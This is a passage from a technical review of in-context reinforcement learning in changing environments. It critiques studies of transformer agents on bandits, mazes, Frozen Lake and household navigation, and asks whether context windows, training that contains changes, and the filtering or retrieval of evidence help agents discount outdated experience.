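Setting the distribution ratio to 1 is also generous. The ratio multiplies small differences across every round, so an average factor of 1.001 per round compounds to about 22,000 over 10,000 rounds. The number of runs needed grows by the same factor. Chen and colleagues argue that the ratio stays near 1 if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. But they prove the necessary closeness for weights that they construct, not for the weights that training finds. Applying it to trained weights assumes that training comes that close, which is part of what needs to be shown.

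The size of the network raises a similar problem. The theorem's best rate requires an $\varepsilon$ no larger than $1/T^3$, and the width of the feedforward layers in the construction grows like $T\log_2 T/\varepsilon$. For 10,000 rounds, this is on the order of $10^{17}$ units per layer. Chen and colleagues' claim that modern language models readily meet the requirements on data and model size is not plausible at these values. Again, a much smaller network may be able to do the same job in a different way.

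Even MASTER would not restart at this scale if it used the thresholds given in the paper. The second test detects a change when the algorithm's estimates exceed the actual rewards on average by at least

$$18\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln T\;\rho(t),$$

where $\rho(t)$ is the base algorithm's error margin after $t$ rounds and is never smaller than $1/\sqrt{t}$. With $T = 10{,}000$, the threshold is at least 23.7, but the gap between two numbers from 0 to 1 can never exceed 1. The threshold drops below 1 only at around 80 million rounds. The first test is stricter still. The theorem remains valid because it ignores constants and logarithms, but at ordinary lengths it doesn't describe an agent that notices the change in A.

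### The experiments with changing bandits

Chen and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model with 16 layers and 16 attention heads on linear bandits. At each round the agent chose among ten actions, each described by 32 numbers. The reward was a weighted sum of the chosen action's numbers, with weights hidden from the agent, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. They compared the model with LinUCB and Thompson sampling, each run alone and inside MASTER.

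The first environment lasted 1,000 rounds. Rewards were between 0 and 1 except during rounds 50 to 100 and 350 to 400, when they were between 3 and 4. The transformer's 100,000 training samples had rewards between 0 and 1, so none covered the higher range. The transformer still did better than the other algorithms in this environment and lost little reward throughout.

This is evidence that it copes with an unfamiliar range of rewards, but the test may not include old evidence that would mislead it about which action is best. The paper describes a change that raises the rewards without altering the hidden weights. If so, the best action stays the same, and an agent that ignored the change would do just as well.

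The second, more demanding environment multiplies every reward by $\cos(2\pi b t)$, where $t$ is the round and $b$ sets the speed of the cycle. When the cosine is negative, the best action becomes the worst. The researchers trained the model on 100,000 samples for each of four speeds, from 0.005 to 0.02, then tested it for 200 rounds at two new speeds.

At a speed of 0.018, where the ranking of the actions reverses about every 28 rounds, the transformer again did better than the comparison algorithms. At 0.025, where the ranking reverses every 20 rounds, the advantage disappeared. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few fast-changing environments. This fits the results, since 0.018 lies between two training speeds, while 0.025 is faster than all of them. The paper plots the regrets as curves and doesn't include a table of values.

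The result at 0.018 is the paper's best evidence that a trained transformer can act well as old evidence becomes misleading, but it is narrower than the theorem. The reversals follow a regular cycle, so a model could learn to estimate the cycle's speed and anticipate the next reversal without detecting a change. All actions share the same hidden weights and the same cosine, so the reward from any one of them provides information about the others, and the agent doesn't have to retry an abandoned action to learn that it has improved.

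The result also depends on which algorithms the transformer was compared with. LinUCB on its own cannot forget, and Chen and colleagues themselves list its dynamic regret as growing in proportion to $T$. If the versions inside MASTER used the published thresholds, their tests never triggered a restart in 200 rounds, and they restarted only at scheduled times. A sliding-window or discounted algorithm would have been a harder test, especially one tuned on the same four speeds that the transformer saw in training.

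The theorem also doesn't explain why the transformer did well in the first environment. For 1,000 rounds and 100,000 training runs, the simplified learning term is about 3,200, which is more than the largest possible loss for rewards between -1 and 1.

### What a trained agent keeps in memory

An age penalty on raw rewards may not be enough if a model stores conclusions drawn from them. *From Memories to Maps* provides evidence that trained agents do this. The study examined a three-layer decision-pretrained transformer on 5-by-5 grids and on branching mazes with up to 127 places. The researchers trained linear decoders to read information from the network's internal vectors and blocked attention to selected items to see which affected the agent's choices.

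On the grids, the vector for each remembered step came to contain the step's position and the direction from there to the goal, neither of which was in the input. In the second layer, the agent relied on remembered steps near its current cell and near the goal, and it could choose correctly without attending to the steps between them. It then headed toward the goal, often along shortcuts it had never seen.

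In the mazes, the network used a different method. From most places, the best move is to go back towards the entrance, and only six places on the way to the reward require a turn left or right. The network marked remembered steps on this route. At the final layer, it needed only the steps that involved its current place, and the marks on those steps helped it decide whether to turn or go back. When the researchers let it attend only to steps off the route, its choices got worse.

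Every task in the study kept its reward in one place, so the following account of what happens when the reward moves is inference. The network uses causal attention, in which each remembered step can draw only on the steps before it. Experience after the move therefore cannot change the marks on earlier steps, and steps on the old route would keep theirs. Steps recorded after the move might carry marks for the new route. At a junction on both routes, the final layer could then receive one mark favouring a left turn and another favouring a right turn.

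To choose correctly, the agent would have to prefer the newer mark. But the network's input has no explicit signal of position, and nothing in its training favored recent steps. On the grids, the agent works out the direction from its current cell when it has to choose, which might make it easier to correct. But its context would still contain rewards at two different cells, and it would have to identify which was out of date.

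A suitable penalty on age could settle the conflict in both cases, because it would reduce the weight of old marks and old rewards in the same way. To check whether a trained agent has learned something like this penalty, researchers could move the goal partway through a maze, wait until the agent has found the new reward, and then block attention to the marked steps from before the move. If the agent's choices improved, the old marks had been misleading it. If its choices were correct and stayed the same, it had already learned to discount those marks.

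## Must training contain changes?

The maze agents in *From Memories to Maps* never saw a reward move during training, so they were never rewarded for discounting old information about where the goal was. According to Run and Ding, training on histories that include changes may teach a model to adapt through context, while training on histories from fixed tasks may teach it that "older high-return behavior should remain trusted".

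People disagree about whether training lifetimes must contain changes. Some think they must, because never forgetting is the best rule for fixed tasks, so a model trained only on those would learn never to forget. Others think a model that has learned how to learn from many fixed tasks could also adapt to tasks that change, just as it adapts to tasks it wasn't trained on.

### What training on fixed tasks leaves open

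On a fixed task, an old observation is as informative as a new one, so a rule that discounts old observations does slightly worse on average. But training shapes a model's behaviour only on the contexts that occur in training, and fixed tasks almost never produce a context that looks like a change. Training on them therefore cannot determine how the model responds to one. The record in the paired test, for example, has 92 successes in 120 pulls of A but only 2 in the last 20. If A's rate were fixed, every ordering of those successes and failures would be equally likely, and the chance of two or fewer successes in the last 20 pulls would be about two in a trillion.

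A model could therefore have a second rule for this situation with almost no loss of performance in training. Suppose it averages the results of all its pulls but starts afresh after six failures in a row. While A's reward rate is 0.9, such a run occurs in about one in 12,000 lifetimes of 100 pulls. After the rate drops to 0.1, six failures in a row take about nine pulls on average. The model loses about 3.5 units of reward, compared with 40 for a model that only averages. The rule would need some refinement, since an option with a reward rate of 0.6 produces six failures in a row in about one in five lifetimes.

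Responding quickly to failures loses more reward when the environment is stable. An agent that leaves A after two failures in a row will leave it wrongly in most stable lifetimes of 100 pulls. Training on fixed tasks therefore discourages fast forgetting, but it has almost no effect on a rule that responds only after a long run of failures. Whether a transformer learns such a rule depends on how it generalises, which we cannot determine from the training loss.

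The evidence on generalisation beyond the training tasks is mixed. Lee and colleagues report that the decision-pretrained transformer generalises to new tasks outside its training distribution. But Ajay, Gupta and colleagues write in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that similar learned policies often work only on the exact distribution of tasks used in training. Berkes, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior*, still describe current methods as either unable to improve beyond the training distribution or dependent on near-optimal data.

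These claims concern unfamiliar tasks, not tasks that change while the agent is acting, so they bear only indirectly on the dispute.

### The comparison that would decide it

The direct test is to train one group of agents on lifetimes with a single fixed task, and an otherwise identical group on lifetimes in which the task sometimes changes. Researchers then test both groups with and without task changes.

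We can compare two ideal predictors over 200 pulls of A. Both start by giving equal probability to reward rates of 0.9 and 0.1 for A. One assumes that the rate never changes, which is the best assumption for fixed tasks. The other assumes a hazard rate of 0.01. The table gives each predictor's extra log loss over the 200 pulls, compared with a predictor that is always given A's current rate.

| Predictor's assumption | A's rate stays the same | A's rate drops after pull 100 |
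|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.7 | about 170 |
| Hazard rate of 0.01 | at most 2.7 | at most 7.3 |

The upper limits come from the probability that the second predictor assigns in advance to the actual schedule. Starting with even odds adds $\ln 2$, or 0.7, to the loss. Allowing for switches that never happen adds at most $-\ln(0.99^{199})$, or 2.0. With one switch, not knowing the schedule adds at most $-\ln(0.01 \times 0.99^{198})$, or 6.6.

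Compared with an ideal predictor that expects no changes, one that expects rare changes does at most 2 units worse if no change comes and more than 160 units better if one does. A trained network may differ from both, so researchers would need all four tests. The decisive test is whether agents trained on fixed tasks recover from a change about as quickly as agents trained on changing tasks. If they do, training need not contain changes. Researchers also need the first group's scores on fixed tasks, because an agent that never learned to use its context would fail after a change for a different reason. The second group's scores on fixed tasks would show how much being ready to forget hurts performance when nothing changes.

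The two groups should also see the same tasks, the same amount of interaction and contexts of the same length. A context with three tasks is more varied than a context with one, and variety alone could improve an agent. One solution is to use the same recorded episodes for both groups, keeping each context to a single task for one group and splicing episodes from different tasks together for the other.

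### Llama 3.1 on Frozen Lake

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, report that a language model with frozen weights recovered after an unannounced change. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with about eight billion weights, on Frozen Lake, a game in which the player has to cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. The model receives the number of its current tile but not the map. It answers with "up", "down", "left" or "right", and gets a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at the goal, in a hole or after 100 steps.

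The training used Q-learning instead of imitation. A Q-value is the total reward that the model expects after an action, with later rewards counting for less. Here the model estimates it from the whole history $\tau$. Training moves each estimate towards the target

$$y = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q_\phi(\tau_{t+1}, a^\star), \qquad \gamma = 0.9,$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action, $a^\star$ is the action that the current network rates highest next, and $Q_\phi$ is a copy of the network that follows it with a delay. For the last action in an episode, the target is the reward alone.

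To collect data, the researchers ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on 250 versions of the game. They shuffled the episodes so that, unlike in algorithm distillation, the data doesn't show a player steadily improving. They then joined 20 to 40 episodes from one map, 20 to 40 from the next, and so on, until the context reached 4,096 tokens (the units into which a language model divides its input). A context usually covered two or three maps.

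Rentschler and Roberts's training contexts contained about one or two changes of map each, included to give the model practice at adapting. In an earlier preprint, they call in-context reinforcement learning "an emergent ability". That description may or may not fit the model's ability to solve new maps, but the model had practised adapting to a change of map during training.

In the tests on fixed tasks, the model played 50 new maps that were three to five tiles wide and high. Its success rate rose from 10 per cent in early episodes to 90 per cent. Over the first 20 episodes, the share of its choices replaced by random actions fell from 100 per cent to zero. The model also improved on maps of six or seven tiles a side, which were larger than any in training, but its success there was limited.

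In the test with a change, Rentschler and Roberts replaced the map after 30 episodes without signalling the change to the model. The new map had different holes and a different size, start and goal. The average reward over 50 trials fell at the change, then rose to almost its previous level within the next 30 episodes. They plot the recovery but don't give a recovery time, and the average doesn't show how many trials failed to recover.

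### Why the score may have recovered

Rentschler and Roberts attribute the recovery to a preference for recent interactions over outdated ones. Training could well have produced this preference. Because the episodes were in random order, an episode's position in the context did not indicate how well the player had learned. Position mattered only because later episodes might come from a different map. But the researchers did not test whether removing or reordering the old episodes changed the model's choices, so several other explanations remain possible.

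The model may have recognised the new map at once. Each map has its own start, so the first episode after the change probably began on a tile number where none of the previous 30 episodes had begun. The effects of the moves could also have revealed the change. If the game numbers its tiles row by row, moving down adds three to the tile number on a map three tiles wide and five on a map five tiles wide. A model could use such clues to select only the episodes that match the current map, wherever they appeared in the context. This would be a sensible way to select evidence, but it would not help if only the goal moved.

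The test change also came at a familiar time, after 30 episodes, when each map in training had lasted 20 to 40. The model could have learned to expect a new map at about that point, much as the networks that Genewein and colleagues trained on regular switches could learn when the switches came. A change after 5 or 100 episodes would test this.

Another possibility is that the old episodes had dropped out of the context. Rentschler and Roberts don't state how much history the model could read in the tests. If the limit was 4,096 tokens, as in training, the context would have held roughly 400 steps, assuming about ten tokens per step including the markers around observations and actions. Training contexts contained 40 to 120 episodes each, so episodes would average three to ten steps, but failed episodes can be much longer. When the model failed, it usually avoided the holes but walked in loops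 until it ran out of steps. Four such episodes of 100 steps each would fill the context and push out the whole record of the old map.

The result would be much stronger if the model could read all 60 episodes. It would then have been doing almost as well as before even though, by the end, half of its record came from the wrong map.

It is also unclear whether the model explored by itself after the map changed. According to the general description of the tests, random actions stopped after episode 20, ten episodes before the change, so the model would have had to explore the second map without them. Yet Rentschler and Roberts report that it tends to settle on poor routes without forced random actions, and they write that in this test it "was allowed to experiment in the new environment". If this means that the random actions resumed, those actions provided much of the evidence that the model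 would have struggled to collect by itself.

The weakness in exploration probably comes from the training. The training target counts rewards only until the end of each episode, so a detour that reveals the goal's location for later episodes adds nothing to the Q-value. The data was also shuffled, mixing successful episodes with failures, so the data for a new map could begin with an episode that showed how to solve it. Training of this kind teaches a model to use evidence about a new map but does little to reward gathering it. Rentschler and Roberts suggest counting rewards from future episodes as a possible remedy.

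Another of their experiments shows an ability that could become harmful after a change. On each of ten maps, the context contained two crossing paths, only one of which led to the goal. The model had to follow part of one path and then switch to the other, and it succeeded on all ten maps. If the two paths came from different maps, combining them this way could produce a route that exists on neither. The reported results of the change test don't show whether this happened.

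Rentschler and Roberts begin their paper with a robot on Mars that loses the use of a limb. This would change the effects of the robot's actions but not its goal or surroundings. All their experiments use Frozen Lake, however, and they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to more complex settings. They did not train an agent on contexts that each had only one map, so their experiment can't show whether the changes in training were necessary for the recovery.

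### Lifelong and continual studies

Researchers studied adaptation to changing tasks before they trained transformers for it. Al-Shedivat and colleagues published *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* in 2017, and Run and Ding list it among work on changing families of tasks. Gradient-based meta-learning, an approach from the same year, trains a network to improve after a few weight updates on new experience. Success with that approach would not settle the question for a frozen policy, whose weights stay fixed. The designer can choose what the agent disregards by basing each weight update only on the latest experience, but a frozen policy has to learn what to disregard during training.

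*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift Via Performing Lifelong In-Context Learning* (Xu, Li and Ren, 2024) trains a variant of the transformer to choose actions by posterior sampling, then keeps the weights frozen. The agent explores while it is uncertain and explores less as it gathers evidence. It significantly outperformed standard meta-reinforcement learning methods, with both sparse and dense rewards, when the test tasks came from a different distribution than the training tasks.

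Xu and colleagues describe a shift between training and testing, although the word "lifelong" could suggest that the task changes during the agent's lifetime. In the running example, this is like training on bandits in which A pays at most 0.6 and then testing on one in which A always pays 0.9. The agent has to learn something unfamiliar, but nothing in its context becomes false.

Their description of exploration also suits a fixed task, since it says that uncertainty falls progressively as the agent acts. An agent that expects changes should become less certain again after a surprising run of failures or a long time without trying an option. Run and Ding cite the study when discussing recovery after changes, regimes that return, and tasks outside the range of earlier experience. The last of these fits the result better than the other two.

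*Towards Unpredictable Worlds*, submitted by Ye Wang, Kaiqian Cui and colleagues to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, is closer to the question. Its subtitle refers to continual in-context reinforcement learning in non-stationary environments. Run and Ding associate it with two suitable measures, recovery time and the area under the reward curve after a change. The second adds up the agent's reward throughout the recovery, so it distinguishes a slow recovery from a fast one that ends at the same level.

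Run and Ding also cite this submission in warning that clearing an agent's history when the environment changes tests something easier than coping with stale evidence. The citations do not show whether the submission's own agents kept their histories or whether their training lifetimes contained changes, and its place in the comparison depends on both. They also do not show which baselines the study used, how fast its agents recovered, or whether their weights stayed frozen throughout. The submission therefore cannot yet count as evidence for either view.

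### How often training should contain changes

An ideal learner adapts much faster if it expects very rare changes than if it expects none, and expecting more frequent changes adds less. If a learner expects A to switch once in a million pulls, the odds that A is good level off at about 8 million to 1 after a long run of successes. Seven failures in a row then bring A's expected payoff below B's 0.5. The learner that expects a switch once in a hundred pulls needs two failures in a row, and a learner that rules out switches needs about 100 pulls after the drop.

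A trained network might not get this benefit from such rare changes. If each lifetime lasts 200 pulls and a switch occurs once per million pulls, only one lifetime in 5,000 contains a switch. Handling it well reduces log loss by at most about 170 units in that lifetime, or 0.03 per lifetime averaged over all lifetimes. Training could easily fail to produce such a small improvement. Changes probably need to be common enough in training to affect the loss noticeably, but they may not need to be as common as they will be in use.

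Changes can also be too frequent in training. In a stable environment, a learner trained to expect a switch once in ten pulls would keep giving up the better option after a single failure.

Ajay and colleagues address a related problem by training a population of policies, each suited to a different degree of shift in the tasks, and choosing among them at test time. This improved results on simulated robotics problems. A similar method might work for the frequency of changes, with separate policies for rare and frequent ones. A single policy could also train on lifetimes with different frequencies of change and learn to infer the current frequency, as the bandit network that tracked volatility did.

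Chen and colleagues' transformer lost its advantage when the ranking of the actions reversed faster than in any of its training data. This is some evidence about the effect of a mismatch between how often changes occur in training and in testing. But neither they nor the Frozen Lake study trained separate agents at different frequencies of change and tested each agent at all of them. In the Frozen Lake study, the test change came at an interval typical of training.

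The kind of change in training may matter as much as the number of changes. A model trained only on visibly different maps may learn to recognise maps without learning that the rewards on a familiar map can change. For decision-pretrained models, Run and Ding propose training contexts in which the observations before and after a change are identical but the rewards differ, so the model has to use the rewards to tell the regimes apart. They also suggest training the model to predict whether a change has occurred.

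In the training histories for algorithm distillation, low rewards just after a change are evidence that the old behaviour has stopped working. If a designer removes those episodes because they look like poor examples to imitate, the model sees one successful policy followed by another and never learns what should prompt the switch.

### Where the studies fall in the comparison

The table arranges the studies by what their training lifetimes contained and what the researchers tested. It leaves out *Towards Unpredictable Worlds*, whose position is uncertain.

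| Training lifetimes | Tested on fixed tasks | Tested with changes during a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed task each | Laskin and colleagues; Lee and colleagues; probably Xu and colleagues | None of these studies, for changes that make old evidence harmful |
| Changes within a lifetime | Rentschler and Roberts, on new maps | Rentschler and Roberts; Chen and colleagues, with cyclic rewards; Genewein and colleagues, for prediction only |

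An experiment that filled the empty cell would decide the dispute. Chen and colleagues' experiment with a jump in rewards does not fill it, because the jump appears to have left the best action unchanged.

In the game with shields and monsters, which is a rough analogy, agents stopped collecting useless shields only if their training episodes had been long enough to include grids without monsters. This gives some support to the view that training must include the later situation, although the other agents may have kept collecting shields because of a habit stored in their weights.

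The filled cells can't provide the comparison by themselves, because the agents in the top and bottom rows differ in much more than whether their training contained changes. For instance, the 90 per cent success rate on new maps doesn't show how much training with changes lowered the Frozen Lake model's performance. To measure that, the researchers would need the score of the same model trained on single maps.

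The Frozen Lake data would make this comparison fairly easy, since the episodes are already in random order and researchers could regroup them so that each context covers one map. They could then fine-tune a second copy of Llama 3.1 on the regrouped episodes and give both copies the same tests. If the second copy recovered as fast as the first after a complete change of map, training would not need to contain changes for the model to handle shifts this easy to see. Moving only the goal would show whether the same is true when the agent has to discover the change from a missing reward.

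## Does a longer history help or harm?

A designer who can't retrain a model can still control how much history it is given. The simplest way to limit outdated evidence is to keep only the most recent part of that history.

### A window as a way to forget

Suppose the learner in the running example averages only its last $W$ pulls of A. Each pull after the drop pushes one old pull out of the window, so after $n$ such pulls its expected estimate of A's rate is

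$$0.9 - 0.8\,\frac{n}{W}, \qquad n \le W.$$

This reaches B's rate of 0.5 when $n$ is half the window, so a learner with a window of 40 stops choosing A after about 20 pulls, however long A was good before.

| Pulls of A in the average | Pulls after the drop until the estimate reaches 0.5 | Reward lost in that time | Standard error just before the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.095 |
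| Last 40 | 20 | 8 | 0.047 |
| Last 100 | 50 | 20 | 0.030 |
| All, with 100 before the drop | 100 | 40 | 0.030 |

If B gave a reward of 0.8, noise would push A's average over a ten-pull window below B's reward about 7 per cent of the time while A was still the better option. With a 40-pull window, this would happen about 1.5 per cent of the time.

The best length depends on the hazard rate $h$. Noise adds $0.09/W$ to the mean squared error of the estimate at every pull. Each change also adds a bias that starts at 0.8 and shrinks to zero over $W$ pulls, and the squares of this bias add up to about $0.64W/3$. If changes are far enough apart, the average error per pull is

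$$E(W) \approx \frac{0.09}{W} + \frac{0.64\,hW}{3}, \qquad \text{smallest at } W^\star \approx \frac{0.65}{\sqrt{h}}.$$

The window that minimises the error of the estimate is 6 or 7 pulls long for a hazard rate of 0.01 and about 21 for 0.001. A window of 40 would suit an environment that changes about once every 3,800 pulls. The window length that loses the least reward also depends on the reward from B.

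A transformer's context window counts every step, including pulls of B. With a window of 40 steps, the agent still leaves A about 20 pulls after the drop. As it pulls B, the old successes on A leave the context first, then the failures, and after 40 pulls no evidence about A remains. A learner that starts by considering every success rate equally likely then estimates A's rate at 0.5 again, the same as B's, so it has no reason to avoid A. If it tries A and fails, its estimate drops to one third and it returns to B for another 40 steps. A short window can therefore restore some of the checking that a confident agent stops doing.

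The same 40-step window makes a recurring regime look new each time. If A's rate alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 every 100 steps, the window can't contain even one full cycle. An agent with a record of several cycles could learn both rates and how long each lasts, then leave or return to A after two or three surprising outcomes. A long history can help an agent cope with change by showing how the environment tends to change.

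### Long contexts in homes that stay the same

The best-known long-context agents benefit greatly from history, but on tasks where old evidence stays correct. AMAGO (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) trains a transformer by off-policy reinforcement learning, so it can learn from data collected by earlier versions of its policy. One network both chooses actions and estimates their value, and it learns with several discount factors at once. *ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) reports that such earlier agents used contexts of a few thousand steps, and it extends them to 64,000.

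The agent is a simulated robot with a camera, placed in an unfamiliar house. At the start of each episode, it appears at a random place and receives the name of a small object, such as a bowl. It has 500 steps to find one and stop within two metres of it. The floor plan, furniture and objects stay in place throughout a trial of many episodes.

Over the first 15 episodes, the agent's success rate rose from 23 to 43 per cent, and a measure that also rewards short routes, with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.188. A transformer that read only the current episode succeeded about 22 per cent of the time. The best version of the agent, trained on contexts of about 4,000 steps, still worked at 32,000 and found more than 55 per cent of its targets after 80 episodes. An RL² agent got worse as episodes accumulated, although nothing in the house had changed. A longer history can therefore harm a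 network that can't use it, even when all of it is correct.

Two changes made the long context usable. The researchers updated the policy several times during each long trial, with growing contexts, rather than only at the end. They also gave every attention layer an extra learned item, where a head can put its weight when nothing in the history is useful. This lets the agent ignore uninformative frames, but it doesn't mark which informative frames are out of date.

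The target changes from one episode to the next, but the input names the new target, and the remembered locations remain correct. Elawady and colleagues also trained the agent not to rely on the order of its older episodes. They shuffled those episodes after each update, reasoning that an episode provides the same information wherever it comes in the trial. This helped slightly on fixed layouts. In a test in smaller homes, an agent trained without shuffling had a final success rate 3 per cent lower.

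If someone moved the only bowl from the kitchen to the bedroom, the agent could treat the old and new locations as two bowls and keep visiting the kitchen. This could happen because the training houses often contained several objects of the same type, and the agent's attention picked out several remembered instances of a target.

Demonstrations carry a similar risk. The agent's success rate was 5 per cent higher with 16 expert routes in its context than after 16 episodes of its own, although it had never trained on expert routes. It would probably also follow routes recorded before a move.

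Moving the objects partway through a trial would test this. The transformer that reads only one episode is a useful comparison because the move can't mislead it. If the long-context agent scored below 22 per cent, its history from before the move would be hurting its performance more than helping. A higher score would be harder to interpret, because knowing the floor plan would still help.

*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) used a maze task from the AMAGO work, in which the agent has to reach up to three goals in the right order. Here too, the agent faced the same maze in every episode of a test. Its target changed after each goal, but the record of a successful episode was still a good guide to the next episode.

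### Old observations that keep influencing the agent

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, tested whether a model learns to ignore history it doesn't need. They used ten simple games, each in two versions with the same rules, actions and rewards. One version shows everything the best policy needs on the current screen, while the other hides some of that information, so the model has to remember it.

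The researchers trained seven kinds of memory network, including a transformer, on the games, with five random seeds each. The policy also received the current screen through a direct connection that bypassed the memory. But on the versions with a complete screen, every kind of memory network scored worse on average than a network without memory.

The size of the loss varied widely. On the easiest version of a game based on Battleship, the network without memory scored 0.70 and the transformer scored 0.20. A recurrent network called the LRU, which also has memory, scored 0.69, so memory does not have to lower the score much. The transformer may also have scored low because it is hard to train, which Wang and colleagues name as one possible cause of such losses.

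To see which frames the networks used, the researchers calculated how strongly a small change in each past frame would alter the estimated value of the actions at the end of an episode. Frames from the first two thirds of the episode had a significant influence in every game and architecture, even though only the latest frame should matter when the screen shows the full state of the game. The researchers call this "value smearing". One explanation they offer is that the networks had overfitted to the sequences their own policies produced. In those sequences, an old frame can help predict the value even when the current screen already contains the same information, so relying on it does no harm in training.

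A longer history can be harmful when it contains something unusual. The researchers added noise to a single frame and watched its effect on later choices. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, one corrupted frame could still change the LRU's preferred action 50 and 100 steps later. They also shuffled the first few frames of an episode, so that each frame was normal and only the order was unfamiliar. This also disturbed later choices, including those of a transformer on CartPole. These examples show that the effect exists, but not how common it is.

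None of the games changed its rules partway through, and the old frames were irrelevant or corrupted rather than stale as in the running example. Still, the result gives less reason to expect that a network will discard old information just because it no longer helps. A window also limits the effect of a bad frame, because a transformer that recomputes everything from its current window isn't directly influenced by the frame once it drops out. A recurrent network can carry traces of the frame in its hidden state for much longer.

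### Selecting evidence by its reward

Instead of keeping the newest evidence, a designer can try to keep the best. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, do this before training, because a model that imitates learning histories also inherits their mistakes. For each training environment, they collected 100 learning histories and scored each one by

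$$U = \underbrace{\frac{\bar R + (R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}})}{2R_{\max}}}_{\text{improvement}} + \lambda\underbrace{\left(1 - \frac{\bar D}{R_{\max}}\right)}_{\text{stability}}.$$

A return is the total reward in an episode. $\bar R$ is the history's average return, $R_{\text{high}}$ and $R_{\text{low}}$ are its highest and lowest returns, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest return possible in the environment. $\bar D$ is the average size of the falls in return from one episode to the next, ignoring the rises. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 1. The procedure then draws histories for the training set with a probability that rises from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. It keeps drawing until the new set is as large as the old one, so high-scoring histories can appear several times.

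Filtering raised the average return on four grid tasks by 9 to 12 per cent across three training methods. When random behaviour made up 30 per cent of the histories, the gain was 12 to 28 per cent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the average gain was 11.7 per cent for algorithm distillation and 46.2 per cent for the planning method of Son, Lee and Kim, but returns fell slightly in two of the sixteen comparisons. Each result comes from three runs. The test environments were new to the model but stayed fixed.

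If the training histories contained changes, the stability score would penalize the fall in returns that follows a change. Suppose an agent's returns rise evenly from zero to the maximum over five episodes. The goal then moves, and the returns fall to zero and climb back to the maximum over the next five. The improvement score is 0.75. The returns fall only once, but by the largest possible amount, so the stability score is zero and the total is 0.75.

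An agent whose returns alternate between zero and a tenth of the maximum has an improvement score of only 0.075, but its falls are small, so its stability score is 0.9 and its total is 0.975. The filter would rank this agent, which has learned nothing, above the one that recovered completely. A large fall is a reasonable sign of poor learning on a fixed task, but if the task changes, the filter would remove the histories from which a model could learn to recover. Scoring each regime separately would avoid this, if the designer knew where the changes were.

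Schmied and colleagues select evidence while the agent is acting. Their agent reads its latest 50 steps and keeps all its finished episodes in an external memory. It converts the recent steps into a vector and searches the memory for segments with similar vectors. It then ranks this shortlist by

$$s = s_{\text{similarity}} + \alpha\, s_{\text{return}},$$

where $s_{\text{return}}$ reflects the total reward of the episode from which the segment came. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The highest-ranked segments enter the network through additional attention layers.

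The method earned more reward than its competitors on Dark Room grids of three sizes, although the competitors read two whole episodes, or 200 to 1,600 steps. It was close to optimal only on the smallest grid. In the mazes, it was the only method that improved over 30 episodes, reaching a reward of about 0.4 on new mazes and 0.65 on training mazes. On robotics tasks and video games, it scored better on average than the comparison methods, but no method improved with experience on unseen tasks. In every test, the memory started empty and filled with episodes from one unchanging task.

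That restriction makes high past reward a sensible guide. If the goal moved, the same rule would favour outdated evidence. With $\alpha$ at 1, a segment from the best old episode scores at least 1 however low its similarity, while a segment from an unrewarded new episode scores at most 1 however high its similarity. The failures that reveal the move would therefore rank last. They could displace the old successes only if enough of them were similar enough to fill the shortlist.

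The agent would probably make good use of those failures if it could see them. In a qualitative analysis on Dark Room, it imitated successful episodes in its context and avoided the routes of unsuccessful ones. But Schmied and colleagues also found cases where it repeated poor actions. They attribute this to training by action prediction, which doesn't teach a model how useful an action is. An external memory can make the problem worse after the environment changes, because an episode that would have dropped out of an ordinary context remains available indefinitely.

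Permanent storage helps when an old regime returns, but the agent has to choose the right record. Run and Ding ask that the record be valid under the current regime, "not merely similar or high-return". One approach is to rank records by how well they predict the latest outcomes. Suppose A succeeded on 90 of 100 pulls in one stored record and on 10 of 100 in another. Ranking by reward always selects the first. After two failures in a row, the probability of that outcome is 0.01 under the first record and 0.81 under the second, so ranking by fit favours the second by 81 to 1. Two successes in a row would reverse this. The agent still has to pull A to obtain those outcomes, so better retrieval would not replace exploration.

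### Adding estimates of value

A model can also keep its whole context window and add an estimate of how well it is doing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* because they found algorithm distillation unstable even on fixed tasks. In Dark Room, one bad episode could lower the model's performance for several episodes afterwards. They suggest that the model reacts too strongly to the noisy return of a single episode.

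Their method starts with an ordinary reinforcement learning run. They save the policy at successive stages of training and label each saved policy's steps with its average discounted return. A transformer then learns to predict both the next action and the label. In use, the transformer adds its own prediction to the context at each step. The context carries over between episodes and drops its oldest steps when full.

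The method had a higher average return than algorithm distillation on all six types of grid task, each tested with 20 unseen tasks. Many of the gains were small because both methods were close to the maximum. On tasks that required unlocking a door, for example, the average return was 0.966, compared with 0.940 for algorithm distillation. The share of episodes with a return at least 5 per cent below the previous one was 0.2 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent. This measure of instability improved on five of the six task types. When the researchers froze the written predictions or replaced them with zeros, returns fell on both task types they examined, so the policy was using the predictions.

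The value prediction can become stale. Zhang and colleagues interpret the model's adaptation as a form of learning in which the credit for each action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next step. Suppose the goal has moved and the agent reaches the old cell. It receives no reward, but if the model still predicts a value of 0.9 and the discount factor is 0.99, the credit is about 0.89. The actual return for the rest of the episode could be zero. Their proof that this kind of credit is less noisy assumes that the value is correct, and a stale value would bias the credit.

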